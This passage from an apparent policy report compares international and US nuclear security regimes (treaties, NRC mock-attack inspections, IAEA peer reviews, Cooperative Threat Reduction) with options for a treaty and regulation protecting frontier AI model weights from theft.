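Suppose a technician steals highly enriched uranium from a laboratory in Belgium, and police find her months later in Morocco. Both countries have joined the Amendment, so both must treat the theft as a serious crime. Morocco must keep her from fleeing, by detaining her if necessary, and tell Belgium it has done so. It can extradite her, using the convention as the legal basis if it has no extradition treaty with Belgium. If it doesn't extradite her, it must hand the case to its own prosecutors "without exception whatsoever".

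The Amendment also stops Morocco from refusing extradition just because the crime was political. Morocco may still refuse if it has good reason to think that Belgium really wants to punish her for her religion, ethnic origin or opinions, among other grounds, but it would then have to put the case to its own prosecutors. They might drop it for lack of evidence, so the convention can't guarantee a trial, but it should keep a thief from finding a safe haven in any member state.

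Belgium must also warn, as soon as possible, the states that seem to be affected. Any party that Belgium asks for help must provide that help "to the maximum feasible extent", subject to the party's own law, and stolen material must be returned. Governments must keep what they learn from one another in this way confidential, and they need not share anything that would endanger their own security.

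The duty to help is weak in practice. Russia has belonged to the convention since 1983, yet it would not help other governments trace the matching packages of HEU seized in three countries. A dispute over the convention can in principle go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but about 40 states, including China, France and India, opted out of this provision when they joined. No government appears to have tried either route over the Russian packages.

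### No inspectors and no numbers

Like the rest of the security regime, the convention gives outsiders no right to inspect. The inspections mentioned in the twelve principles are carried out by the state itself. Parties must tell the IAEA which laws they have passed, but they don't have to report whether those laws work. Neakrase still has to urge parties to submit the required information.

No binding numerical standard applies to protection at home either. The category table and its minimum levels of protection still bind states only for international transport. A state must have an "appropriate" regime within its borders and apply the twelve principles as far as is "reasonable and practicable". It can also exempt material that it reasonably decides doesn't need such protection. A government with a suitable law, an underfunded regulator and a badly guarded store could claim to comply, and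 the claim would be hard to disprove.

The convention does not cover military stocks, which include most of the world's HEU. Its preamble records only an understanding that states will guard these stocks stringently.

Even a supporter like Neakrase doesn't want the 2027 conference to become a formal assessment of each country. That is probably realistic, since governments talk more openly about their problems when nobody is assessing them. But without such assessments, almost nobody can say how much the convention has improved security. Its effect on criminal law is easier to see, because courts and legislatures work in public.

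### Two other legal routes

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention deals with what people do with radioactive material rather than how states guard it. The UN General Assembly adopted it in April 2005. It took effect in July 2007 after 22 ratifications and now has more than 120 parties. The convention makes it a crime to possess radioactive material, or make a device from it, with the intent to kill, seriously injure or cause substantial damage. It is also a crime to damage a nuclear facility, with similar intent, in a way that risks a release of radiation. The convention covers far more than bomb material, so it would apply to someone planning to scatter a hospital's radioactive source in a city.

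The nuclear terrorism convention's duties on prosecution and extradition closely resemble those in the physical protection convention. It is vaguer on security, since parties need only make "every effort" to adopt appropriate measures, taking the IAEA's recommendations into account. It adds detailed rules for seized material. The state that seizes the material must make it harmless, place any nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, and return it to its owner after consulting the other states involved.

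UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, binds every UN member, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. The resolution has this force because the Council used its powers to deal with threats to peace. The Council acted shortly after the exposure of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist whose network had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution requires all states to refrain from helping non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to make it a crime for such groups to acquire them, and to control the related materials. These controls include accounting, border and export checks, and "appropriate effective" physical protection.

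The convention and its Amendment are the only binding treaties on physical protection. The IAEA calls them the only binding undertakings, but Resolution 1540 had already required states to protect material domestically for 12 years when the Amendment took effect. However, 15 governments wrote the resolution's rules for everybody else, and many states that had no say have been slow to carry them out. A committee collects national reports but can't inspect anyone, and the resolution's standard of "appropriate effective" protection is no more precise than the Amendment's wording.

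### Rewriting the duties for weights

A convention on model weights could borrow a good deal of this. The table compares the main duties.

| Duty in the nuclear treaties | Version for weights | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| State protects material on its territory through laws and a regulator | The same, for every copy on its territory | Well |
| Licence holders have prime responsibility | Developers and the cloud companies that host weights share it | Well, if the rules settle who does what |
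| Exporter gets assurances before a shipment | Developer's home state gets assurances before weights go to a foreign data centre | Well |
| Theft is a crime in every member state | Unauthorised copying, transfer or use is a crime | With new definitions |
| Member states prosecute or extradite suspects | The same | Badly if the suspect works for a government |
| States warn others after a theft | The warning also covers what the stolen model can do | With changes |
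| Security details stay confidential | The same | Well |
| States recover and return what was stolen | Websites remove copies, and cloud companies refuse to run them | Badly |

The duty to get assurances may be the most useful one to borrow. AI companies rent computing power in many countries, and a model is only as secure as the worst-protected site that holds a full copy. If the United States let companies put their best weights only in countries that had promised a certain level of protection, countries that wanted the data centres would have a reason to make the promise. Under the nuclear convention, responsibility passes from one state to the next along with the shipment. But when a company copies weights to a second country, the first still has its copy, so both states would be fully responsible.

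Defining the protected object is harder. The convention defines nuclear material by a short list of isotopes, which has needed no change since 1980. A convention on weights would have to specify which models it covers, probably by the computing power and capabilities already discussed, and what counts as a copy of one. A compressed version, an unfinished version saved during training, and the key to an encrypted file should all count, because a thief might take any one of them. The convention should exclude weights that the developer has published, because otherwise millions of people could become criminals by downloading them.

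Any numerical thresholds in a convention on weights would have to be easy to change. If algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a threshold on computing power written today would be too high by a factor of about 90,000 after 11 years, roughly the time states took to bring the Amendment into force. The nuclear convention's general language has lasted better. Neakrase argues that it already covers cyberattacks and attacks using AI, because it doesn't specify how a thief gets in, though some member states prefer a narrower reading. A treaty on weights should therefore set out broad duties and leave the numbers to a technical body that can revise them every year.

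The crime needs a new definition because in many legal systems theft means depriving the owner of something, and a company whose weights are copied still has them. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime already requires its members, which include the United States but not China or Russia, to outlaw unauthorised access to computers. But an employee who copies weights may have had permission to use the computer, and someone who later buys the file may never have broken into one. A new convention could cover both the employee and any buyer who knew the weights were stolen.

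Courts also need to know which countries can try the case. Under the physical protection convention, a state must be able to try crimes committed on its territory or by its citizens. Suppose a hacker in one country uses a rented server in another to copy an American company's weights from a data centre in a third. The data-centre country and the hacker's own country would have clear claims, while the United States might have none under these rules. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention partly solves this by letting a state claim jurisdiction when the victim is one of its nationals. A convention on weights should state explicitly that nationals include companies.

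Warnings about stolen weights would have to go further than warnings about stolen uranium. A government that learns of missing HEU can alert its neighbours and its border police. If a model that can find software flaws gets out, every country is exposed and needs to know what the model can do and which systems to fix first. Under the nuclear convention, a state also need not tell others about criminal proceedings when the thief and the stolen material both stay in that country, so Russia would not have had to report on the case against Smirnov. This exception would make no sense for weights, because nobody can be sure that every copy stayed in the country.

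The distinction between civilian and military use would also be a problem for a convention on weights. The nuclear convention can exclude military material because it is usually a separate stock, but an army and a company's customers may use the same AI model. If the convention excluded military copies, someone could steal the model from a defence ministry's badly protected servers, however well the company guarded its own copy. States would probably refuse to let outsiders set rules for military networks, but they could promise to protect military copies at least as well as civilian ones.

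Recovering stolen weights fails because finding one copy doesn't remove the others. The best substitute is to make stolen copies harder to use. States could require websites to take them down and cloud companies to refuse to run them. This would hinder a criminal gang without enough chips to run the model at scale, but it would do almost nothing against a state with its own data centres.

### When the thief is a government

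The nuclear treaties mainly assume that the thief is a criminal or terrorist whom every government wants to catch. Their criminal provisions apply to individuals, and both the Amendment and the Nuclear Terrorism Convention largely exclude the official acts of armed forces when other international law governs those acts. Neither commits states not to steal from one another.

This gap has rarely mattered, because states that want plutonium or HEU have usually made their own. There has been at least one seriously suspected exception. In the mid-1960s, a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for about 100 kg of HEU, and some American officials came to believe that it had gone to Israel. Nobody proved it, and processing losses may explain some or all of the shortfall.

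The most capable suspects in a theft of weights are states, and a worldwide convention would need those states as members. The duty to prosecute or extradite would therefore fail in the most important cases, where a state ordered the theft. Many countries, including China and Russia, do not extradite their own citizens, so they would have to refer the case to their own prosecutors, who would be investigating an officer for following the government's orders.

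States could add a promise not to steal weights, for which there is a partial precedent. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets over computer networks to help its companies compete. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement also covered only theft for commercial advantage, so a government that stole weights for its military or intelligence services could claim to have complied.

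Great powers can also protect themselves and their friends from the consequences of breaking a promise. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how this has worked with nuclear and chemical weapons. The IAEA could investigate Iran's secret nuclear work, but only the Security Council and individual governments could punish it. The deal that followed lost much of its force when the United States withdrew in 2018. In 2021 the members of the chemical weapons treaty suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia blocked harsher measures in the Security Council. Wasil still thinks international inspectors are useful because they establish facts that governments might otherwise dispute, but expects compliance to rise and fall with relations between the major powers.

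These cases count more against a promise not to steal weights than against a promise to guard them. Keeping weights on isolated servers makes them harder to steal whether the thief is a gang or the Chinese intelligence service, and the protection works even if the company's government can't identify the thief. Under the physical protection convention, each state already promises to protect the nuclear material it holds. States could therefore agree on a convention on weights that is aimed openly at non-state thieves, as the nuclear one is, and still make espionage harder.

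Getting China interested may be harder. Several of its strongest models, such as Kimi K3, are open-weight, so there is no need to protect their weights from theft. A convention on guarding weights would therefore mostly protect American companies, and China might see it much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. China shares an interest in keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists, and that interest would grow if Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models. For now, China might want something in return, such as access to chips, which the United States would be reluctant to give.

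### Drafts of a larger treaty

There appears to be no published draft of a convention devoted to protecting weights. The closest detailed texts propose much broader controls on AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft would ban any training that uses more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model belongs in its top class. It would also require groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in declared facilities under international monitoring.

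Its enforcement goes far beyond that of the physical protection convention. A new agency could inspect a suspected site within 24 hours if a majority of its 15-member council agreed. In an emergency, its director could change the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. This procedure is a good model for adjusting the numbers in a convention on weights. As a last resort, member states could sabotage or bomb facilities to stop the development of superintelligence, even in countries that had not joined.

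Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a similar ban led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. At first, only these two countries would sit on the governing council, but others could join later. They concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist, and propose a series of smaller steps towards it.

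Both proposals concentrate on stopping new models rather than guarding existing ones, but they would make the strongest existing weights far more valuable to steal, because nobody could legally train a replacement. The draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would also let the new agency demand copies of models in training, which would make the agency's servers a target. The agency would have to maintain "robust security practices", which is hardly more specific than the nuclear convention's "appropriate" regime. Either agreement would need to include something like a weights convention.

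Proposals for AI also conflict with the nuclear Amendment over sabotage. The Amendment requires states to prevent and punish it, whereas the draft treaty would authorise it against forbidden AI projects and *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of it to deter rivals. Governments that wanted to keep sabotage as an option would not sign a convention that outlawed attacks on data centres, so a convention on weights would probably have to cover only theft.

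### Whether to start now

The best argument for starting negotiations soon is how long the nuclear treaties took. The convention entered into force 12 years after the 1975 call for a binding agreement, and its Amendment took almost 11 years from adoption to enter into force. At the same speed, negotiations on a weights convention that began in 2027 would produce binding duties in the late 2030s. Several useful parts of such a convention would also be inexpensive and fairly uncontroversial. Governments could name contact points for warnings, make selling stolen weights a crime and agree to extradite sellers, without settling which models need SL4.

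Critics can reply that a treaty written now might lock in the wrong rules, because developers can't yet buy the hardware that the strongest protection would need and there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. They can also argue that a promise without inspections could make governments complacent, and that negotiations would take up the time of the few officials who understand the subject, when national rules could improve security sooner. Wasil adds that experts still dispute whether, when and how the threats from AI might unfold.

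These are good reasons to keep the first text short, but not to delay it until after a disaster. A modest convention among the countries that develop frontier models or host their weights could cover crimes, warnings and the protection of copies held abroad, and leave technical security levels to national regulators. It could be open to China without depending on its signature. It would do little to stop the most capable spies, but it would discourage companies from putting weights wherever security is cheapest.

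A convention on weights would suit a rule that brings it into force after a small, fixed number of ratifications, since a handful of countries hold most of what needs protecting. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention required only 22 ratifications and took effect less than two years after it opened for signature. The treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states and still has not taken effect 30 years after it opened for signature.

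If the United States and China did agree to keep weights from terrorists, the Security Council could impose that duty on every country at once, as Resolution 1540 did for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Britain, France and Russia would also have to not veto it. The resolution would target non-state groups, so none of the five permanent members would have to promise to stop spying.

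## Making private operators comply: guidance, licences, inspections and peer review

Treaties and Security Council resolutions bind governments, but private companies own most frontier weights. Companies also hold nuclear material, some of it good enough for bombs, and governments have decades of experience making them guard it. Private ownership is therefore not the basic difference between the two fields that critics of the nuclear analogy often say it is.

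### Private companies with bomb-grade uranium

Russia's nuclear industry is state-owned, but private companies run most American nuclear power plants. Two privately run sites also hold Category I quantities of HEU, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, make fuel for the US Navy's reactors. The companies employ the guards, while the NRC licenses the sites, inspects them and can order them to stop work.

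Strict rules can therefore apply to private companies, but the United States did not impose them at first. From 1954 American firms could use nuclear material under licence, and for more than a decade the government said little about how they should guard it. Officials assumed that companies would protect the material because it was expensive and they had to pay for whatever they lost. The unexplained HEU shortfall at the privately owned Apollo plant helped persuade officials that making companies pay for losses was not enough. People who trust AI companies to protect their weights out of self-interest are making much the same assumption.

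### From international advice to a penalty

The rules that nuclear companies follow often start as advice from the IAEA. Its Nuclear Security Series has four tiers of documents. The top tier has one document, which sets out fundamentals, and the second has three that give recommendations, including INFCIRC/225. The lower two tiers contain implementing guides and more detailed technical guidance. A committee reviews each draft and sends it to governments for comment, which takes time. The current version of INFCIRC/225 dates from 2011, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* describes early meetings on the next revision.

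Suppose the guidance recommends that nobody should enter a vault alone. This recommendation has no legal force until a government puts it into law or regulations. In the United States, the operator then writes a security plan that explains how its site will follow the rule, for example by fitting a door that needs two passes to open. The regulator reviews the plan, and the licence obliges the operator to follow it. Inspectors check the door's records against the plan. If somebody went in alone, the regulator can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine or, in a serious case, suspend or revoke the licence.

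The security plan turns a general rule into promises that an inspector can check, and the company has to keep them because it can't operate without a licence. The IAEA takes no part in enforcement, though it helped 13 governments write their laws and regulations in the year to June 2025.

The amended convention gives licence holders prime responsibility for protecting nuclear material. A draft IAEA guide (2025) also applies this principle to sensitive information, which is more like model weights than nuclear material is.

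RAND's security levels could serve as guidance for protecting model weights, but most of the steps that follow guidance in the nuclear regime are missing. No regulator approves an AI company's security plan before the company trains a model, and the company has no licence that a regulator could revoke.

### Mock attacks on American plants

The NRC carried out 162 security inspections in 2025 and recorded 64 findings, 48% fewer than the year before. It put 62 of them in its lowest categories of significance. The decline may partly reflect reduced inspection. A government shutdown stopped inspections for six weeks, and from June inspectors generally made only the minimum number of checks. Findings per inspection also fell, from about 0.68 to 0.40, but inspections with fewer checks would also find fewer problems.

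Power plants were weakest in computer security, which accounted for 41 of their 61 findings even though only 9% of the inspection procedures that the NRC completed there dealt with it. The NRC expects the number of these findings to fall as the plants' programmes mature. Companies with long experience of physical security still struggled to secure their networks, which is a warning for anyone hoping to copy this system for model weights.

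The NRC also runs "force-on-force" exercises, because paper checks can't show whether guards would win a fight. Its inspectors first walk around the site, study the guards' positions and rehearse attacks on a model of the plant. They then design attacks that probe the weaknesses they found, with advice from serving special forces soldiers. A mock attack team carries out these attacks with simulated weapons and explosives. The plant keeps its normal guards on duty while a second group defends against the mock attack.

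In an exercise at a power plant, the attackers try to reach enough safety equipment to cause a release of radiation. At the two HEU sites, they may also try to steal material. The attackers' abilities are based on the design basis threat. Each site must have an exercise at least every three years.

The NRC ran 33 exercises in 2025 and rated the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. From 2018 to 2025 it recorded eight ineffective exercises, all of which led to findings of the lowest significance. The details are secret, so outsiders can't tell how close the attackers came or whether the significance rating was reasonable.

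These results are much better than those of the 1990s. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them, the guards failed to stop mock attackers from simulating a meltdown, even though the owners knew about the tests in advance and had strengthened their security. The industry lobbied against the programme and the NRC cancelled it that summer, then brought it back after staff members leaked their objections to the press. The NRC was about to let plants test themselves when the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed the politics. In 2005 Congress required the exercises by law.

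Self-testing is now coming back. In April 2026 the commissioners who head the NRC decided to let operators help plan the mock attacks and to stop labelling the results effective or ineffective. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the agency will only observe one exercise that the operator runs, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), an NRC official argues that operators know their buildings best, so their scenarios should be more realistic, and that both sides will learn more if nobody is trying to win. He adds that the NRC will still choose the target.

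In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC's own staff supported a larger role for operators but warned that the quality of scenarios could vary and that the arrangement might look like a conflict of interest. They wanted the NRC to keep running two exercises per visit, because a single exercise can end quickly or test only one route. The industry is also drafting the scoring method that will limit how many features of the design basis threat an exercise can include. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has criticised the industry for decades, calls the move to observation "legally dubious" because the 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations itself.

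He seems right to worry most about that last step. An operator can make an attack more realistic by helping plan it, but if it also supplies the attackers, it decides how good they are. The changes apply only to power reactors for now, though the staff intend to extend them to the HEU sites where appropriate.

An AI company could run a similar exercise by hiring hackers to try to steal a dummy file as large as its real weights. Companies already pay outsiders to test their security, but they choose the testers, decide which systems are off limits and can keep the results private. A law on weight security should specify who picks the attack team and who sees the results, two points that the nuclear industry spent more than two decades trying to change in its own exercises.

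### Reviews by foreign experts

Governments can also request a review from the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which the IAEA set up in 1995 and which sends a team of foreign specialists. The team always reviews the country's laws and its regulator. The government decides whether the team also visits nuclear sites or looks at transport, radioactive sources or computer security. According to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, the team compares what it sees with treaties and the agency's guidance, and agrees its conclusions by consensus.

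The host gets a confidential report about two months later, according to the IAEA's *100 Nuclear Security Good Practices from 100 IPPAS Missions*, and the public gets a press release. With the host's permission, the agency adds good practices to a database that only governments' named contacts can open. The database held over 500 entries by May 2025.

The first IPPAS missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996, and the hundredth went to Zambia in 2023. The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) reports that more than 60 countries have hosted one. The agency completed another five in the year to June 2025. By the IAEA's count, 60 of the first 100 missions were in Europe and only two were in North America. Twenty-two of the 100 were follow-up visits, so after most missions no team returned to check whether the host had taken its advice.

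The agency credits IPPAS with "tangible improvements" in security. That is plausible, since a government that asks for advice probably means to use some of it, but outsiders can't check because the reports are secret. That secrecy also persuades governments to let foreigners see their weak points. Because reviews happen only on request, a government with something to hide can avoid one. The Stanley Center's *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (2016) proposed making the reviews general practice and linking them to national checks on whether operators comply with their licences, with industry taking part. This would reduce the self-selection, but states have kept the service voluntary.

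Allies could fairly easily start peer reviews of security for model weights. Britain could invite American and Japanese specialists to review how it supervises the data centres that hold frontier models. AI companies would be more nervous than most nuclear operators, because a reviewer who learns how a company protects its weights may also learn how it builds and runs its models. Reviewers would need to come from governments rather than rival companies, and be barred from joining a competitor soon after the review.

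### What other industries show

Nuclear power is one of several American industries in which companies must meet a common security standard. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared the nuclear regime with those for chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and defence contractors, among others. They also interviewed 17 people from government, cybersecurity and the AI industry.

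All the regimes have four elements: a body with the authority and staff to run the system, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Where an element was weak, companies complied less. The grid's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies ignored them until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. The office that enforces the health-records rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. The chemical regime has had no force since Congress let its legal basis expire in 2023.

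Self-certification proved a poor substitute for inspection. The US Department of Defense used to let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found that some lacked multifactor authentication, a control that RAND places at SL1. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract. Outside checks can fail too. Some of the scanning tools used to certify payment-card security missed known flaws.

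Detailed rules are easy to follow and enforce, but a company may comply with them without thinking about whether its security works. Rules that set only the outcome let each company choose its own method, but the regulator then needs enough expertise to judge the company's plan. Outcome-based rules probably suit most weight security, because data centres differ and the technology changes quickly. Some basics, such as two-person approval and complete access logs, are simple enough for detailed rules.

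Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI.

| Option | Who it would cover | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law and enforced by a new institute in the US Department of Commerce | Every developer of high-risk models | High, with protection against state attackers as a goal | Heavy |
| Security approval as a condition of selling AI to federal agencies | Companies that want the business | Medium | Medium |
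| Certification by an industry consortium | Companies that join | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation, with government help on standards, intelligence and testing | Nobody is obliged | Low | Very light |

Under the first option, a developer would register its model and receive a risk tier based on the computing power used in training. It would submit a security plan for approval and face inspections, government hacking tests and fines that increase with the seriousness of the offence. The institute could also suspend the developer's operations. The nuclear system is similar and also requires an approved security plan.

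The ratings are the researchers' judgement. They say there was too little public data on security performance to tell which existing regime works best, and they spoke to few current employees of AI companies. They don't recommend a single option, and suggest that the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous one thinks the models are. If theft of a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon, only the first option looks adequate, since the others let the least careful company choose not to take part.

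### What the law requires now

Existing law is closest to self-regulation with some penalties. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

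Under the code, each signatory should define a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The code lists measures such as encryption, access limits, independent security reviews and a register of every device and place that holds the weights. An earlier draft referred to RAND's SL3, but the final text lets the company choose the level. The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights, and it doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

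California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against theft or tampering. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on chips.

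SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and use it quietly for years without the company having to report the theft. The definition of a reportable incident has also caused trouble in federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still lacked a settled definition four years later.

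In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued an export rule that came closer to nuclear practice. It required a licence to send the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 calculations to much of the world, with exceptions for companies from the United States and its close allies. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced it was rescinding the rule and wouldn't enforce it. As of early December 2026, no general licence requirement for exporting weights appears to have replaced it.

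The Illinois law will add a duty to adopt safeguards when it takes effect in January 2027. Stricter state bills have mostly failed, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the laws that passed are modest and mirror existing industry practice. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* accordingly treats the laws of California, New York and Illinois as building blocks for a national system.

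Under both the European code and SB 53, a company largely writes its own standard and is legally bound by it. This is stronger than a purely voluntary policy because the company can be penalised for breaking a published promise, but it gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A nuclear operator also writes its own security plan, but the regulator decides which attackers the plan must defeat and can reject a plan that wouldn't stop them.

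### Why AI companies are harder to license

Nuclear companies needed the government's permission from the beginning. The state had invented the technology and owned the material, so it could set conditions before it let anyone in. AI companies built their products first and had customers, investors and lobbyists before most governments had considered requiring licences. Imposing licence conditions on AI companies is therefore harder, because it restricts work they are already free to do.

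AI companies also compete on speed. An electricity company can spend a year improving the fences at a nuclear plant that will run for decades, but an AI company that pauses for a year may have nothing left to sell. Security therefore costs an AI company more in practice, even if the equipment costs the same. A regulator who took a year to approve a security plan would either stop the company or approve a plan for a model that was already out of date.

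American nuclear regulators could draw on expertise from government laboratories and the armed forces, but most people who understand how frontier models run work for the companies that make them, and a government would struggle to match their pay. Governments know more than companies about foreign spies, however, so neither side could write a good standard alone. A government could charge the companies to pay for inspectors. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on those it regulates.

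Regulators' capacity matters because a duty can lapse when nobody has time to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposed federal framework that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The center couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. A rule on weight security with the same deadline would be weakest when several companies finished new models at once.

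The small number of frontier developers makes inspection easier. More than a million organisations fall under the health-records rules, so the regulator can audit only a sample. A handful of inspectors could visit every American frontier developer several times a year, though the cloud companies' data centres would add to the work.

### The case against mandates

Opponents of mandatory rules argue that frontier models are so expensive to make that their owners already want to protect them from theft, and that the leading companies have the money and skill to do so. They also warn that strict standards could shut out small competitors that lack a security department, and slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on. Some critics object to regulating models at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe the view that governments should instead regulate how people use AI, to spare developers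 "burdensome licensing regimes and thickets of technical standards".

A company has a reason to protect its weights, but only to the extent that it would bear the loss itself. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that a new control costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. The control would save the company only $40 million a year on average, so the company would not buy it, even though the average saving to everyone, including the company, would be $440 million a year. Mitch and colleagues give this reason for the rules on chemical and nuclear plants, where most of the harm from an attack would also fall on outsiders.

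A common rule would narrow the gap that competition widens, at least among the companies it covers. Regulating how models are used can't replace such a rule, because a thief won't obey the restrictions.

A threshold can easily address the worry about small companies. SB 53 already has one based on revenue, though a capability test should eventually override it as training costs fall.

The argument about China is more serious, but it is also a reason for security. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead and a new standard would delay it by two. A theft would wipe out that lead. If the only aim were to stay ahead, the standard would be worth the delay if it cut the chance of theft during that period by more than two ninths, or about 22 percentage points. SL3 measures might not achieve this against a determined state, while SL4 measures might, but would probably cause a longer delay.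 A government should therefore fund the slow work on secure hardware early, so that a stricter standard delays companies less when it takes effect.

The critics' strongest argument may be that governments write rules badly and then fail to update them. An independent review found that the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants had not been revised in more than a decade, and some companies said it no longer applied to them. For model weights, even two years between revisions would be too long. A law could address this in the same way as a convention, by keeping the duties fixed and revising the technical requirements every year. Attack tests would show where the standard was out of date.

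Congress might not pass such a law. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* draws on three rounds of questions to 24 American experts in early 2025. They doubted that most of the 11 kinds of measure they considered were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical over the three rounds. They answered before California and Illinois passed their laws, but there is still no federal equivalent. Without waiting for Congress, the government could make security a condition of its AI contracts. That would reach companies that want federal business, but if the condition covered only the systems that agencies buy, it would leave out the unreleased models that a foreign spy might want most.

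## Paying for a rival's security: Cooperative Threat Reduction

Licences, inspections and fines only work if the holder of the material can afford to comply. In the 1990s Russia held more weapon-usable material than any other country and could not afford to secure it. The United States paid for locks, fences and alarms there, even though Russia had been its main enemy, because a bomb made from stolen Russian plutonium could go off in an American city.

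### What the Soviet collapse left behind

Soviet nuclear security relied on heavy surveillance of workers and severe punishment of offenders, but the plants had little modern equipment for detecting theft. This system weakened badly after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), an audit for the US Congress, Russia inherited about 603 tonnes of HEU and plutonium, enough for almost 40,000 bombs, in forms that one or two people could carry away.

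In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister revealed that the country had up to 1,200 tonnes of HEU, much more than American analysts had thought. Many of the people who handled it were going unpaid. In a July 1994 cable, the US embassy in Moscow reported that workers at Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories had received no pay for three months (National Security Archive, 2014). The embassy warned that this made theft more likely, and by then Smirnov had already stolen uranium from Luch.

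In late 1991 Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The programme became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR). It paid for safer transport and storage of warheads, and for destroying missiles and their silos. It also helped Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan send the warheads on their territory to Russia, and the last of these were moved in 1996. From 1992 to 2006 Congress authorised about $9 billion for this and related work by the Defense and Energy departments.

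### Locks first, sensors later

The Energy Department became mainly responsible for securing the material, as opposed to the warheads. In 1995 it set up a separate programme for material protection, control and accounting, which made upgrades in two phases. Rapid upgrades took six to 12 months. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, put seals on containers and introduced a two-person rule. Comprehensive upgrades usually took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerised accounts.

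The department accepted security below American standards so that its budget would cover more material. It planned first for a dishonest employee or a small gang, rather than terrorists with explosives, and put barriers close to the material, where a thief couldn't avoid them. At Mayak, a plutonium producer in the Urals, it laid one-ton interlocking concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. The blocks delay a thief at the last step, after he has passed several points where sensors or cameras could have raised the alarm.

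The table combines the 2001 audit with a later one, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007).

| | February 2001 | End of September 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | Russia | Russia and others |
| Buildings on the department's list | 252 | 210 |
| Fully upgraded | 81 | 124 |
| Partly upgraded | 34 | 51 |
| Material in upgraded buildings | 192 tonnes | About 300 tonnes |
| Spending to date | $558 million (to September 2000) | $1.3 billion |

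The two lists aren't quite comparable. The first included 104 buildings where Russia had restricted access and no American-funded work was under way, while the second covered only buildings the department planned to secure. Even so, the programme was cheap. It spent $1.3 billion on 300 tonnes, which is about $4,300 per kilogram, or roughly $110,000 for each 25 kg, the amount of HEU the auditors thought a bomb might need.

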